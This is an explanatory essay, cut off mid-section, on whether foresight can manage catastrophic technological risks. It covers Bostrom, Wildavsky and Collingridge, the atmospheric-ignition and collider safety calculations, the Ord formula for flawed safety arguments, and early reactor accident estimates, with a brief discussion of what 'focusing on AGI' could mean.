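# Can deliberate reasoning manage catastrophic technological risk, and should it focus on AGI?

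## What the question is and how it is argued

People have mostly made dangerous technologies safer by learning from failures. Steam boilers burst, aircraft crashed and medicines injured patients, and engineers and regulators then found the causes and changed the designs or the rules. This method works, although people die in the process. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, counts civil aviation among the method's successes, with fatal accidents in long-term decline. But the method requires that people survive the failure and find its cause before the harm has spread too far.

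Some technologies may not meet those conditions. A catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on the scale of many millions of deaths or the breakdown of societies. An existential risk is the chance of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Survivors of a catastrophe could still learn from it, but extinction would leave no survivors.

People try to manage catastrophic technological risks by deliberate reasoning, meaning explicit analysis before the event through calculation, forecasting, decision rules and organised debate. The first question is how well that works, and the second is whether it supports concentrating on artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI is AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds them. Writers set different thresholds for AGI, so two people who disagree about when it will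 arrive may be forecasting different things.

### The argument against trial and error

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted dangers by scope (personal, local or global) and intensity (endurable or terminal). Existential risks are both global and terminal. The world wars, the Black Death and AIDS were dreadful but do not qualify, because humanity as a whole survived them.

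Bostrom argued that societies shaped their institutions and attitudes toward risk by trial and error, through dealing with repeated wars, epidemics, earthquakes and industrial accidents. An existential catastrophe has never happened and could happen only once, so a policy of waiting to see what happens, limiting the damage and learning from it cannot work. He concluded that people need foresight about new kinds of threat and a willingness to take decisive preventive action, accepting its moral drawbacks and economic costs.

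He also gave reasons to expect too little of both. People may not fear a disaster as much as they should if nobody has witnessed one. Markets will also probably supply too little reduction in extinction risk, because it is a global public good that benefits everyone, including those who paid nothing.

James Burton, in *Thinking with Whitehead about Existential Risk*, restates the difficulty using an idea from the anthropologist Gregory Bateson. Organisms solve particular problems by trial and error, but over many trials they also learn how to learn, forming habits that work for a whole class of problems. Dealing with existential risk requires those habits without the trials that normally produce them. Burton also warns that if people treat a catastrophe as a single event that either happens or does not, they may neglect the process that leads up to it.

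The complaint bears on the scope of Bostrom's argument, which rules out learning from the final disaster but not from near misses or from earlier, smaller failures of the same technology. Bostrom allowed for this in the case of asteroids, where impacts by small bodies help to estimate the chance of a large one. But he thought most of the serious existential risks have no such precedent.

### Expected value and the priority of extinction

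Much of the case for giving these risks priority runs through expected value, the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability:

$$EV = \sum_i p_i v_i$$

In an invented example, a health programme will certainly save 10,000 lives, while a rival programme would lower the chance of human extinction by one in a million. With about 8 billion people alive, the rival saves 8,000 lives in expectation, fewer than the health programme. If extinction would also prevent 100 billion future people from living, and their lives count equally, the rival's expected value rises to 108,000 lives, more than ten times that of the health programme. But if the rival lowers the chance of extinction by only one in a hundred million, the figure drops to 1,080 and the health programme again saves more.

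Most of the dispute is about those shifts. The philosopher Derek Parfit, whose reasoning Burton recounts, compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was greater than the difference between peace and the first war, since the survivors of a 99% war could have descendants. On this view, even tiny reductions in the risk of extinction outweigh large and certain benefits. But the result also depends on a probability that nobody can measure directly. Bostrom thought it would be misguided to put the chance of existential disaster below 25%, which he called his subjective opinion. He added that even a chance of about 1% would merit very serious attention, because so much is at stake.

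In his 2002 paper Bostrom also turned the priority into a rule of thumb, which he named Maxipok. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* describes the rule as saying that a person who wants to do good impartially should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. The rule is simpler than a full expected-value calculation because it ignores differences among the futures in which humanity survives and keeps its potential. In *Against Maxipok*, MacAskill and Assadi (2026) object to ignoring these differences. They argue that the rule assumes possible futures cluster at two extremes, but that early decisions about global institutions, or about the values built into powerful AI, could make a surviving civilisation permanently better or worse.

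The concept behind the rule, existential catastrophe, is also unsettled. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Hilary Greaves (2023) surveys the proposed definitions and asks whether such a catastrophe is a loss of potential or a fall in the expected value of the future.

### The case for resilience

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky (1979), in *Trial Without Error*, thought that the demand for foresight made people less safe. He wrote it as a letter to *American Scientist* a few days after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. He argued that people learn only through error. The first models of a technology are rarely reliable, so pioneers suffer from the faults and later users benefit from the repairs. In his view, a rule that allows no trial without a guarantee against error would have blocked the steam engine, and it stops the process that produces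 safety.

Possible harms also vastly outnumber those that have occurred, and ruling them out one by one is extremely expensive. Wildavsky thought this expense did harm of its own. Small producers cannot afford it, so activity moves into a few large organisations, and society spends on prevention what it would need in an emergency. In his view, heavy anticipation makes accidents rarer, but it makes the unexpected ones worse because the response is late and uniform and society has fewer reserves.

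His alternative was resilience, "the capacity to respond to the unexpected by overcoming difficulties after they occur". For energy policy this meant using several sources of power, so that a country could cope if one failed for any reason. Wildavsky said he would want to limit nuclear power if it were ever about to dominate the industry. Wildavsky and Wildavsky explain in *Risk and Safety* that preventing a harm requires knowing what it will be, how probable it is and what remedy will work without making things worse, whereas recovering from one requires wealth, knowledge, organisation and communications, which are useful even against troubles nobody predicted.

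Wildavsky developed the theory in *Searching for Safety*, which does allow for anticipation. According to the sociologist James Short in *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise* (1990), Wildavsky preferred anticipation when people can both predict a change well and know well what to do about it. If either is missing, he wanted more resilience and less anticipation, since prevention based on poor knowledge may do more harm than good.

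Short objected that science and public monitoring discovered many of the hazards people now avoid, and that some of that monitoring might not exist if governments had not acted in advance. Short also argued that companies do not reliably learn from errors when doing so conflicts with their short-term interests, and that damage to the biosphere may be approaching a threshold beyond which recovery is impossible, the one situation resilience cannot handle. Because society keeps getting safer, Wildavsky also inferred that the benefits of new technologies must outweigh their dangers. That safety record is weak evidence about extinction because, as Bostrom pointed out, observers will always find themselves on a planet that has survived so far, however many others were destroyed.

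Wildavsky did not really deny the special case. In the letter he wanted society to guard against "the most likely or most dangerous" evils and rely on resilience for the rest. A year earlier, in *The Prophylactic Presidency*, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) had described conditions in which the slightest error could spread through a whole system and cause catastrophe. They accepted that people would then need to anticipate the difficulties from which they could not recover. He and Bostrom disagree about how much foresight can achieve, which is a smaller difference than their slogans suggest. Bostrom's argument shows that resilience fails against extinction, but not that anticipation succeeds. Foresight is needed most for new dangers, where people have the least of the knowledge it requires. The same disagreement has since returned in AI policy, where some researchers propose resilience as the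 main defence.

Morone and Woodhouse (1988) take a position between these two in *Averting Catastrophe*, a study of how the United States had regulated toxic chemicals, nuclear power, genetic engineering, threats to the ozone layer and the greenhouse effect. They agreed that plain trial and error is a poor method where a mistake affects the whole globe, cannot be undone or takes decades to become apparent; persuasive evidence against the pesticide DDT took about twenty-five years to accumulate. But they found that regulators took precautions rather than simply waiting for disasters. Regulators set up protections against the worst outcomes and, in some cases, assumed the worst where they were uncertain. They also ran tests to learn how likely and how severe a harm might be, which helped prevent or limit some potentially grave errors.

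### The dilemma of control

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described the same difficulty as a problem of timing. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), he observed that avoiding a technology's harmful effects requires both knowledge of the effects and the power to change the technology, and that people usually don't have both at once. Early on, they can change a technology easily but do not know enough about its consequences to justify doing so. By the time the consequences are clear, other technologies and habits have developed around it, and control has become expensive and slow.

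Marvin Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, describes Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 its design and use were easy to change, but nobody could have predicted air pollution on today's scale or the trouble with lead in petrol. Now the harms are easy to see, but the car is very hard to change. The dilemma is worse for an existential danger. Controlling the car late is difficult but can still be attempted, whereas a technology that could end humanity in one failure might be controllable only at the early stage, when least is known about it.

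Collingridge thought early prediction was hopeless and instead recommended decisions that are easy to correct because mistakes show up quickly and cost little to fix. In *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Genus and Stirling highlight remedies of his that later writers have neglected, such as keeping several technical options open and building many small units instead of a few large ones. They also note that knowing how similar decisions have turned out may be enough to avoid a big mistake, even without detailed knowledge of the new technology.

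Croy replies that this advice still depends on prediction. Flexibility costs money, and nobody can decide how much of it to buy without some idea of how frequent and severe the mistakes will be. An engineer in 1908 could not have budgeted for monitoring a form of pollution that nobody expected. The reply seems right in general, though it has less force where the possible loss is total, because one can then prefer a reversible choice without a precise forecast. That preference still requires some reason to think that *this* technology could cause such a loss, or else the same caution would apply to every invention.

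Experience since 1980 suggests that the dilemma is real and often manageable. *Social Control of Technological Risks* reviews about forty years of regulation and finds that control has gone best in three sorts of case:

- The technology is new but the way it does harm is familiar. A new engine burns fuel and emits known gases, and regulators already know how to measure and limit them.
- Competent organisations build precaution into a fairly small number of facilities or standard designs, as in aviation and nuclear power.
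- The risk comes from scientific research itself, before anyone deploys the result.

Control has been less successful where the mechanism of harm is newly discovered, where the harm depends heavily on how people and governments respond to the technology, and where the technology is a diffuse and weakly defined capability. AGI seems to belong in this group, at least once it leaves the laboratory. Even in the successful cases, according to the article, regulation usually lagged behind the harm before catching up, and this counts as success only if nature does not collapse suddenly in the meantime.

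### Three meanings of focusing on AGI

Nothing so far singles out AI. Bostrom's 2002 paper ranked the ways humanity might suddenly go extinct, roughly by probability, and "badly programmed superintelligence" came fourth, behind the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the shutdown of a computer simulation we might be living in. He offered the order as a basis for discussion, but a person can accept his whole case against trial and error and still rank another risk above AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the central figure of the rationalist movement, which teaches explicit reasoning with probabilities, settled on AGI, but he needed further premises to reach that conclusion.

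"Focusing on AGI" can also mean different things, including building AGI safely before others build it carelessly. That plan makes sense if somebody will build it anyway, if a careful developer can make it safe, and if arriving first gives that developer some lasting influence. Bostrom made a related argument for getting superintelligence early. He wrote that humanity would have to face its dangers at some point, and that a superintelligence could meanwhile advise on policy and shorten the period in which people had dangerous nanotechnology but no defence against it.

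Managing the risk from AGI can mean preventing its development, either permanently or until someone knows how to control it. This approach assumes that developers cannot make AGI safe in time and that a prohibition would hold. Bostrom doubted that anyone could stop a feasible technology with large commercial potential. But in the same paper he argued that a coalition of states should restrict advanced nanotechnology until defences existed and, if persuasion failed, use force against a state that refused to join.

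Focusing on AGI can also mean making it the main subject of research on catastrophic risk. This makes sense only if AGI is a larger, more neglected or more tractable problem than other risks, such as engineered pandemics or nuclear war. A researcher can believe that without having a settled view on whether anyone should build AGI or ban it.

Each of these aims needs its own argument. Evidence that AGI could be disastrous is a good reason to study it, but on its face a reason against building it. Showing that some developers would evade a ban does not show that a careful developer would succeed. The easiest premise to assume without argument is that AGI will arrive whatever anyone does. The plan to build it first depends on that premise, which must be false for the plan to prevent it to work.

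### Four questions for each case

Following Bostrom's conclusion is hard because people have to see a danger coming, act on it, and keep acting despite the sacrifices involved. They can fail at any of these separately, so it helps to ask four questions about every case. Did anyone identify the danger while people could still do something about it? Did they estimate its size correctly? Did the estimate change what people did? And did people stick to the decision once it required sacrifices?

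The correctness of an estimate is usually the hardest thing to establish. If experts put the chance of a disaster at one in ten and it does not happen, they may still have been right, because a disaster with those odds usually does not happen. Later research sometimes settles the question by showing that the disaster was physically impossible. Otherwise, one has to examine how the experts reached the number and whether it fits a longer record of similar events.

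A correct warning can also have no effect. Bostrom's example is the nuclear arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union, which happened even though people had predicted it. A decision that requires no sacrifice when people make it is weak evidence that they will keep to it when a rival pulls ahead or the forbidden work becomes valuable.

A good outcome does not prove that the reasoning was good. Morone and Woodhouse began their study by asking why the United States had suffered no catastrophe from its risky civilian technologies. The explanation could have been luck, harm that had not yet appeared, one-off reactions that taught nobody anything about the next danger, or a deliberate process that worked. Telling these apart requires finding out what people knew at the time and what they did because of it.

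## Calculating whether an experiment could destroy the world: the atomic bomb and particle colliders

At least twice, physicists have had to calculate whether an experiment might destroy the world, once with the first atomic bomb in the 1940s and again with a new generation of particle colliders around 2000. They couldn't run a small trial and learn from a failure, so they relied on calculations, concluded that the danger was negligible and went ahead. They left an unusually full record of what they knew, including some of their mistakes.

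### Igniting the atmosphere

The first atomic bombs worked by fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei. Fusion, which powers the Sun, joins light nuclei and needs enormous heat because nuclei are positively charged and repel one another. In 1942 Edward Teller, a physicist in the American bomb project, suggested that a fission explosion might be hot enough to start fusion in the air. If fusing nitrogen nuclei gave off enough energy to ignite the air around them, the reaction could spread through the whole atmosphere. According to Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Teller took the worry to other physicists, including Hans Bethe, who headed the project's theoretical division.

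Such a reaction spreads only if each newly heated region gains energy faster than it loses it. The gain depends on how often nitrogen nuclei meet and fuse at a given temperature. The main loss is radiation. Hot nuclei share their energy with the electrons around them, which radiate it, and the radiation escapes because air is transparent. The physicists could compare the two rates at each temperature. The atmosphere's ignition point would be the temperature, if any, at which the gain overtook the loss.

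Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller made this comparison in LA-602, a Los Alamos report of August 1946, a year after the first bomb test. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with one another, so they assumed the worst case, in which every pair that touched would fuse and release 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV) of energy. The losses still exceeded the gains at every temperature. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reprints their summary, in which radiation losses "always overcompensate the gains due to the reactions".

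They called the ratio of energy losses to gains the safety factor. It fell as the temperature rose, reaching low single figures near 10 MeV, roughly a hundred billion degrees. But a bomb would have to heat a ball of air more than 50 metres in radius to that temperature before a reaction could sustain itself. They calculated that this would take the complete fission of more than a thousand tonnes of material even if all the energy heated the air, and they expected at most about 1% of it to do so. In a fireball that large, electrons would also lose energy by colliding with light, which increased the safety margin further.

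The three ended less firmly than they began, admitting that some more complicated mode of burning might still be possible. They called further work "highly desirable" because their argument was complex and had little experimental support. In October 1945, Teller had told Enrico Fermi that the risk had been greater at the first test, when the conclusions rested on longer extrapolations from known facts. Later work supported the conclusion. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, of the Livermore weapons laboratory, calculated that exploding the oceans would take twenty times as much deuterium (heavy hydrogen) as seawater contains and a bomb of 20 million megatons. They found that neither Earth's air nor its oceans could sustain such a reaction under any circumstances.

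The best-known number from this episode, three in a million, probably did not come from any calculation. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with Arthur Compton, a senior physicist in the project. By her account, Compton had decided to stop the test if the chance of a global catastrophe exceeded three in a million, and calculation had put it slightly lower. The Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, could not see how any meaningful calculation would produce such a figure, since LA-602 contains no probability and nothing from which to derive one. He asked Bethe, who replied through a colleague that Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large. Compton apparently never corrected Buck, so Kent inferred that he had probably given her the figure. If Compton meant what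 he said, he was prepared to accept about 7,000 expected deaths, since well over two billion people were then alive.

### Castle Bravo

Eight years after LA-602, weapon designers from the same laboratory got a calculation badly wrong. On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini in the Marshall Islands. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) recounts that the designers predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. The fuel contained lithium-6, which the designers expected to react, and lithium-7, which they treated as inert. In the explosion, lithium-7 also broke up and contributed most of the energy. Fallout spread over parts of the Marshall Islands and onto a Japanese fishing boat, killing one of the fishermen.

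The designers understood the relevant physics but had left something out when they applied it to this bomb, in a test they knew was dangerous.

Bravo is not direct evidence that LA-602 was unreliable, because the two calculations had different purposes. Bravo's designers wanted a best estimate of the yield and set a contribution to zero where they were ignorant, whereas Konopinski, Marvin and Teller wanted an upper limit and so assumed the maximum. Still, Bravo's designers underestimated the yield by a factor of two to four, and the smallest safety factor in LA-602 was about that size. At a temperature of 10 MeV, an equally large oversight could have used up the margin. LA-602's conclusion was safe because it also rested on the fact that no bomb could come near that temperature over the volume required.

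### Strangelets and cosmic rays

The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), at Brookhaven National Laboratory, smashes gold nuclei together at almost the speed of light to recreate matter as it was just after the Big Bang. In *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk*, the law professor Eric Johnson (2016) describes how the public came to worry about it. In 1999 readers wrote to *Scientific American* fearing that the collider would create a black hole. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied that it could not, but raised another possibility, the strangelet, which he also thought harmless.

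A strangelet is a hypothetical lump of matter containing strange quarks as well as the up and down quarks of ordinary nuclei. A stable, negatively charged strangelet would attract nuclei and convert them into more of itself until it had consumed the Earth. Brookhaven's director asked four physicists, including Wilczek, to review this scenario and two others, a black hole and the collapse of empty space into a lower-energy state.

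In the revised version of their report, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, list what a strangelet disaster would require:

- Strange matter is stable in bulk.
- Very small lumps of it last long enough to do harm.
- A collision of heavy nuclei can produce such a lump.
- Its stable form carries a negative charge.

They thought each of these unlikely. For instance, the collisions are extremely hot, so expecting one to leave a cool, bound lump of matter is like expecting a furnace to make ice. One model they considered generous implied one dangerous strangelet per $10^{46}$ collisions. With about $2 \times 10^{11}$ collisions planned over ten years, the probability of producing one would be about $2 \times 10^{-35}$.

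They also had an argument that relies less on theory. Cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have been colliding with matter and with each other for billions of years, often at higher energies than any collider reaches. If such collisions could cause a disaster, we should see the results. The argument is strongest against the collapse of empty space, because a collapse would spread at the speed of light. About $10^{47}$ comparable collisions have happened close enough, and long enough ago, for a collapse to have reached us. Dividing RHIC's $2 \times 10^{11}$ collisions by that number gives an upper limit of $2 \times 10^{-36}$ on the risk.

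The comparison with nature is less exact for strangelets. The Moon has no atmosphere to shield it, and over five billion years its surface has undergone about $10^{28}$ collisions between iron nuclei without turning into strange matter. But a cosmic ray strikes a stationary target, so any strangelet it made would fly on at high speed and probably break up in the lunar soil. A head-on collision at RHIC could leave a strangelet almost at rest. Cosmic rays also contain about 100,000 times less gold than iron, so the Moon's survival provides little evidence about collisions between gold nuclei.

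Arnon Dar, Alvaro De Rújula and Ulrich Heinz, three physicists writing for CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, tried to close these gaps by considering cosmic rays that collide head-on in space. Any strangelets these collisions produced would drift into newly forming stars and blow them up, so the observed number of supernovae limits how many strangelets the collisions can produce. This argument works only if a strangelet lasts long enough to reach a star. One that decayed within a few years could still be fatal on Earth without doing any visible harm in space.

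The two arguments therefore fail under different assumptions, and a determined enough pessimist can choose assumptions that defeat both. Jaffe and his co-authors replied that those assumptions require very odd physics, and that setting aside the evidence from nature does not make a dangerous strangelet any more likely. They seem to be right, but their reply makes the case for safety depend more on theory, and the appeal to nature was supposed to reduce that dependence.

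### "A comfortable margin of error"

The first version of the Brookhaven report, in 1999, treated the Moon's survival as strong reassurance on its own. Kent showed that it was much weaker than the panel had thought. Suppose that $p$ is the chance that RHIC causes a catastrophe in its planned ten years. On the panel's most conservative assumptions, the Moon would by now have met about $10{,}000p$ dangerous strangelets, and its chance of surviving them all would be

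$$P(\text{Moon survives}) = e^{-10{,}000\,p}$$

If RHIC were certain to destroy the Earth ($p = 1$), the Moon's survival would be almost impossible. Kent guessed that this had reassured the panel. But the public needed to know that even a small chance of destruction could be ruled out. At $p = 1/10{,}000$ the exponent is −1 and the Moon survives with a probability of 37%, so its survival is no real evidence against a risk of 1 in 10,000. In this case, which the panel had described as leaving "a comfortable margin of error", someone who wanted 95% confidence could exclude only risks above about 3 in 10,000.

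Kent's article originally gave the figure as 1 in 5,000, and Johnson repeated it. Johnson later tried to derive the figure from the panel's report but could not, so he wrote to Kent, who found that he had mistakenly doubled the probability. Kent published the correction in 2015.

The panel had responded to Kent's criticism much earlier, in 2000. Its members refined the calculation, which lowered the bound tenfold to 1 in 100,000. They also dropped the word "comfortable" and declined to say what level of risk would be acceptable.

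These figures are upper bounds. The true risk may be zero, and Kent thought it was exactly zero if current theory is correct. To judge whether the bound alone could justify going ahead, he multiplied it by the world's population, then about six billion. The revised bound allows up to 60,000 expected deaths. The main bound from Dar, De Rújula and Heinz, 2 in 100 million over ten years, allows 120. Kent argued that no government would have authorised RHIC if it were certain to kill 120 bystanders, and that a gamble with the same expected toll is at least as bad. De Rújula called the multiplication "absurd". But British rules on radioactive waste limited the yearly risk of accidents that might kill about five people to one in a million, and allowing the same number of expected deaths from a catastrophe that would kill everyone would mean limiting its risk to about $10^{-15}$ a year.

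The CERN team also made a simpler mistake. They concluded from a risk bound of 2 in a billion per year that RHIC would be safe to run for 500 million years. If the true risk were as high as the bound, a run that long would more likely than not destroy the Earth. Excellent physicists writing to reassure the public misread their own numbers, though none of these errors shows that RHIC was dangerous.

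### The changing case for the LHC

The main worry about CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which started in 2008, was that it might create black holes. Johnson (2017), in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, traces how the safety argument changed. In 1999 physicists stated that no collider in the foreseeable future could reach the energy needed to make a black hole. Two years later, two teams of theorists showed that under certain assumptions the LHC could. A CERN group answered in 2003 that any such black hole would evaporate almost at once through Hawking radiation, which theory predicted but nobody had observed. In 2004 one of the pioneers of that theory questioned it, and CERN commissioned new work.

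The physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano published the result in 2008. They argued that tiny black holes should decay quickly, as several different theories predict. If they did not decay, they should keep their electric charge, and the charged ones that cosmic rays produce would have stopped inside the Earth long ago. If black holes neither decayed nor kept their charge, they would either grow so slowly that the Earth would reach its natural end first, or fast enough to have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can see are very old.

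This argument was better than those it replaced, partly because critics had attacked the earlier ones, but the people making it still had a stake in the answer. All five members of the safety group that CERN set up in 2007 were physicists in its own theory division. John Ellis, one of CERN's leading theorists, later called the reviews "a foregone conclusion", meaning that the evidence from cosmic rays settled each new worry as it came up. Johnson thought that the reasons changing while the confidence stayed constant might be evidence of motivated reasoning. The same thing would happen if the conclusion were true and had many independent supports, so we can't tell from the history which explanation is right.

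### A formula for flawed safety arguments

Ord and his co-authors turned this unease into a formula. Let $X$ be the disaster and $A$ the statement that the safety argument is sound. Either the disaster happens and the argument was sound, or it happens and the argument was flawed. These exclude each other, so their probabilities add:

$$P(X) = P(X \text{ and } A) + P(X \text{ and not } A)$$

The chance that two things are both true is the chance of one multiplied by the chance of the other given the first. Therefore

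$$P(X) = P(X \mid A)\,P(A) + P(X \mid \text{not } A)\,P(\text{not } A)$$

A safety calculation supplies only $P(X \mid A)$, the chance of disaster if the argument is sound. In the example that Ord and colleagues use, that chance is one in a billion. They suppose a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster if it is:

$$P(X) = 10^{-9} \times 0.999 + 10^{-3} \times 10^{-3} \approx 1.001 \times 10^{-6}$$

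The overall risk is about one in a million, a thousand times the calculated figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. Keeping their assumptions about flaws and changing only the calculated figure gives the following:

| Chance of disaster if the argument is sound | Overall chance of disaster | Share due to a possible flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 9,900 | 1% |
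| 1 in a million | about 2 in a million | 50% |
| 1 in a billion | about 1 in a million | 99.9% |
| 1 in a trillion | about 1 in a million | more than 99.99% |

Once a calculated risk is below about one in a million, making the calculation more precise achieves almost nothing, because the whole calculation could still be wrong. Allowing for that possibility hardly changes large estimates, such as the several per cent chance of extinction by AI that some forecasters give. It nearly always raises tiny estimates, such as one in a billion, because almost any doubt about the calculation implies a higher risk than that.

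The assumption that one argument in a thousand is flawed seems generous to the scientists. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received the scrutiny that papers in the top journals do, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They count about 30 steps in the CERN team's strangelet paper, so even an error rate of 1 in 10,000 per step gives a 0.3% chance that the argument fails somewhere. An argument can fail in its theory, in its arithmetic, or, as with Bravo, in the model that applies the theory to the case.

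In 1999 NASA lost a spacecraft to a software error soon after treating such errors as a negligible risk to another. Before its plutonium-carrying Cassini probe swung past the Earth that August, the agency put the chance of an accident at less than one in a million. According to Johnson's 2016 article, NASA's analysts allowed 3 in a trillion for software errors and 7 in 10 billion for errors in the design of the navigation. Cassini passed safely, but weeks later NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter because some of its software used English units where metric ones were needed.

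### Objections to the formula

$P(X \mid \text{not } A)$, the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed, is hard to estimate. Engineers doing a probabilistic risk assessment of a reactor can start from the failure records of pumps and valves, but there are no records of strangelet accidents to start from. Ord and colleagues admit that nobody has much idea what the number should be, so they ask how low it would have to be for the risk to be acceptable. Suppose society would accept up to 1,000 expected deaths from running the LHC. With 6.5 billion people alive, the overall risk must then stay below about 1.5 in 10 million. If the chance of a serious flaw is only 1 in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15%. They thought it overly bold to assume the chance was that low without an argument, and concluded that the existing safety report should not be the last word on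 the LHC's safety.

A physicist could fairly answer that 0.15% is not a demanding target. "Flawed" covers everything from a slip in the wording to a complete misunderstanding of matter, and most flaws don't change the conclusion. The claim about 500 million years, for example, was wrong, but the error made no difference to what RHIC could produce. Even if the argument from the Moon fails completely, a disaster would still require all four conditions that Jaffe and his co-authors listed. The formula does not measure how much weight these points deserve. It shows only that we cannot treat a calculated risk of $10^{-9}$ or $10^{-35}$ as the actual risk. Anyone who believes the actual risk is that small needs to give a separate reason for trusting the calculation to that degree.

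Independent arguments can provide part of that reason. If two arguments for safety each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and the flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. But if a flaw in one makes a flaw in the other 10% likely, that chance is one in 10,000, so adding the second argument reduces the chance of error by a factor of ten instead of a thousand. Kent warned that the theoretical and empirical arguments for RHIC's safety were linked in this way, because the evidence from cosmic rays depends on assumptions about how strangelets would behave. The arguments for the LHC's safety also share some physics, although Giddings and Mangano designed each layer of their argument to apply if the previous one failed.

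Arguments can also fail together because the same people made them. The judge and legal scholar Richard Posner, whom Johnson cites, pointed out that every member of the Brookhaven panel either planned to take part in RHIC's programme or wanted its results for his own work. In an earlier paper, *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, Kent proposed that one team should make the case for safety and another should try to break it. He noted that physicists normally drop a hypothesis that has a 1% chance of being right, a habit that misleads them when even a one-in-a-million chance of error is alarming. RHIC had been running for five years when two outsiders, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom, pointed out that its safety case had not allowed for the bias that arises because only survivors are left to observe. After correcting for this, they still put the risk below one in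 a trillion per year, though the correction relied on further assumptions that could be wrong.

Some critics say the formula would forbid everything, because nobody can prove that dropping a pencil is safe. Ord and colleagues answer that there is no plausible way for a dropped pencil to destroy the world, so not dropping it is just as likely to be fatal and the two risks cancel. This answer is less convincing for experiments at the edge of knowledge, where an imaginative person can always propose some mechanism, and the formula doesn't specify when a mechanism is plausible enough to count.

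Two considerations keep it from being a general ban. Many novel experiments repeat something that nature has already done on a far larger scale, so they pass easily. Benefits also count, and Kent conceded that research like RHIC's has some small chance of leading to a discovery that saves a great many lives, and that this chance need not be small compared with $10^{-15}$. When estimates of both risk and benefit are this speculative, comparing them does little to settle whether an experiment should go ahead. The comparison can still show that a risk deserves more work before the experiment starts, which for a collider usually means a delay.

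### What the physicists did with the answers

A physicist inside the project raised the danger to the atmosphere about three years before the first test. Work in 1979 confirmed that those who dismissed it were right. Their calculations do not seem to have changed the test, but a correct finding of no danger gives no reason to change anything. Only Compton's remark suggests that anyone had decided in advance what result would stop the work, and Bethe did not believe the number. At Bravo, the physicists neither saw the danger in time nor estimated it correctly, and people in the Pacific bore the consequences.

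Physicists had analysed whether colliders could make empty space collapse by 1983, long before RHIC ran. The strangelet question became public only in 1999, when RHIC was nearly complete. This was late, since Jaffe and his co-authors remarked that the question could have come up before earlier heavy-ion experiments at Brookhaven and CERN, which they thought more likely to produce a strangelet, though the chance was still immeasurably small. Nothing since suggests that their conclusion about RHIC was wrong. Years of safe running support it less than one might expect, because a strangelet could take many years to grow to a noticeable size.

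The estimates did not change the experiments. Kent understood that the US government had authorised RHIC partly because of the panel's original report, and he knew of no attempt by Brookhaven to seek approval again after the revision. In 2003 the laboratory's website still directed readers to the uncorrected version. RHIC later ran beyond its planned ten years, produced more collisions than its designers had intended, and used nuclei, including uranium, that the panel had not considered. Opponents of the LHC went to court, but Johnson (2009) reports in *The Black Hole Case* that no case got past questions of jurisdiction to a ruling on the danger.

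We don't know whether physicists would have given up an experiment they badly wanted, because no calculation ever gave them reason to. The Brookhaven panel had refused to name an unacceptable level of risk, so it had no limit to apply when the programme grew. Kent wanted institutions to agree on such limits before anyone proposed a particular experiment, and to have people with no stake in the result check whether the experiment met them.

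## Nuclear reactors and nuclear weapons: estimates of disaster set against the record

Unlike the physicists who checked the first bomb and the colliders, reactor engineers have failure records to work from. Reactors have also run long enough for us to compare an early estimate of disaster with what happened. The chance of nuclear war is harder to estimate. There is no agreed figure, and the evidence is mostly false alarms and accidents that did not start a war.

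### Estimating the chance of a meltdown

A reactor makes heat by splitting uranium atoms. Operators can stop the splitting within seconds, but the radioactive fragments in the fuel keep producing heat, at first a few per cent of the normal output. If the cooling fails, this heat can melt the core, which holds the fuel, and radioactive material may escape.

In 1957 Brookhaven scientists working for the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) estimated that a worst-case reactor accident could kill 3,400 people and do $7 billion of damage. The AEC, which then both promoted and regulated nuclear power, polled experts on the likelihood and settled on about one in a million per reactor per year, while admitting that nobody would ever know the exact figure. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021), written by the regulator's official historian, describes the AEC's attempts to improve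 on this estimate in the 1960s. One contractor's data could not rule out a major accident every 500 years of reactor operation. Another method, which mixed data with judgment, gave probabilities between $10^{-8}$ and $10^{-16}$ a year. The AEC's regulatory staff thought the estimates useless, and the agency did not publish them.

In 1972 the AEC tried again, under Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Sixty people worked on his study over three years, at a cost of about $4 million. By the time they finished, Congress had moved regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which published the work as the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975). Engineers usually call it WASH-1400. It was the first full probabilistic risk assessment of nuclear power, meaning that it estimated the chance of a disaster by combining the failure rates of the parts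 that would have to fail to cause one.

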